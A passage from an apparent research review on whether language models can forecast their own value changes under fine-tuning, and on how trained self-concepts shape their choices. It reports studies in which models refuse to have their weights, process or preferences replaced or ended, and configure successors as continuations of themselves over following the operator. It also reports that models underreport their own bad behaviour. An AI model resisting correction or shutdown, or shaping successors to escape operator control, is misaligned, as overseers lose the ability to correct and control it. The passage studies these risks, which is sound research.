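Claude's forecasts based on human psychology were too large. Where it predicted a sizeable side effect, the actual effect was usually about 0.6 times as large, and each extra unit of predicted change was associated with only 0.45 units of actual change. Claude also predicted no effect in some cases where the effect was large. For example, training models to sound certain lowered their agreeableness by 2.2. Americans' forecasts of their own life satisfaction had both faults too.

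A forecaster's errors can also depend on what it is told. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether models could predict how far another model's training loss would fall. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts its training text. It doesn't measure values, but forecasts of it can be compared numerically with the real result. For one group of runs, Claude Opus 5 saw only the loss so far and underestimated the remaining fall, predicting a median of 0.67 times the real figure. When the prompt also stated how many times the training would go through the data, it predicted 2.71 times the real fall, usually because it expected the model to start memorising. The same information moved GPT-5.6 Sol only from 0.51 to 0.66.

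There is good evidence that models predict the wrong changes, but the evidence that forecasts predict too little change is thin and concerns outside forecasters. A better test would ask each model for the probability that each trait will rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers could then add up the probabilities of change and compare the total with the number of traits that changed. They could also ask each model for the same forecast about another model given the same training data. Since models tend to report less bad behaviour in themselves than in AI agents generally, they may well predict fewer harmful changes in themselves.

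### Refusing a change and vouching for a later self

The realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues described keeps its goals because it knows what each modification would do. A language model that tried to protect its values in the same way would often refuse the wrong training. It might welcome 50 examples of cooperative behaviour that make it more willing to help with harmful requests, or resist data that would not have changed it.

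A model's claim that it will still be safe after training is weak evidence that it will be. Hunter and colleagues conclude that developers can't assume harmless fine-tuning leaves harmful traits unchanged, and should repeat safety tests after any fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues see forecasting as especially important when AI systems run their own training experiments and no person is there to notice a misaligned model. But they think even their best method must improve before it can reliably guide the choice of training data.

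Researchers tried using the forecasts to filter training data, with a classifier removing the examples that seemed responsible for predicted faults. On the small model Qwen3.5-4B, this cut the average rise in faults from about 2.1 to 0.9 percentage points, while removing the same number of examples at random increased it to 4.1. On GPT-4.1, random removal worked better than removal based on the forecasts. In long conversations with an AI auditor, the filtered version of GPT-4.1 was not clearly safer than the unfiltered one.

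Developers could train models to forecast better. Training on past outcomes raised Inkling's AUROC from 0.553 to 0.682, but Inkling was forecasting other models. Training a model to forecast itself would also change the model, as happened when Blandfort and Pawar trained models to describe their present behaviour. On their test of demographic bias, the models' self-reports improved, but so did a forecast based only on other models, because the training had made the trained models behave more like the other models.

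Whether a model would object to being changed is a separate question, and it depends partly on what developers tell the model about itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, fine-tuned five models on statements about what the word "I" refers to. In some versions, "I" meant the model's weights, the numbers that make up the network. In others, it meant the running process, the whole family of related models, the model's goal or its preferences. The researchers trained each version on 1,200 short dialogues, after removing any statement of a wish, an intention or a value judgement.

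The models then read that a maintainer proposed to replace or end one of these things without harming their work, and chose whether to approve. They also answered questions about copies and successors. The table shows averages over the five models.

| What the model learned that it is | Rise in refusals to have that thing replaced or ended | Calls an identical copy itself | Approves an unneeded copy of itself | Trains its successor as its own continuation |
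|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | – | Under 1% | 15% | 4% |
| Its weights | 45 points | 70% | 53% | 11% |
| The running process | 52 points | 0% | 24% | 10% |
| Its model family | 27 points | 39% | 42% | 48% |
| Its goal | 8 points | 80% | 43% | 44% |
| Its preferences | 24 points | 83% | 45% | 43% |

The models chose between fixed options in imaginary scenarios and could not act on their choices, and the researchers ran each training only once. But the pattern held across nearly all the models, and it is a clear case of spillover because the dialogues never recommended refusing anything.

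The last row is the most relevant to value drift. These models had learned that a change in their preferences would make them a different individual, which is close to what Parfit said about the Russian nobleman. They became more likely to refuse a new set of preferences, although they had read nothing in training to suggest that becoming a different individual is bad. Hao and Ho point out that developers can't avoid the issue by saying nothing about it, because a model will form some idea of itself from the rest of its training.

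Models trained to identify with their whole model family became 17 to 35 points less likely to refuse changes to their weights, process, goal or preferences. But when they could configure a more capable successor, they made it a continuation of themselves in 48 per cent of choices and made it follow the operator in 43 per cent. The untrained models made it follow the operator in 96 per cent.

Hao and Ho see this as a risk when AI systems help to build their successors. The risk does not come entirely from the self-descriptions. In another scenario, where the successor could keep the model's preferences or receive different ones, models trained to identify with their preferences passed them on 96 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for untrained models.
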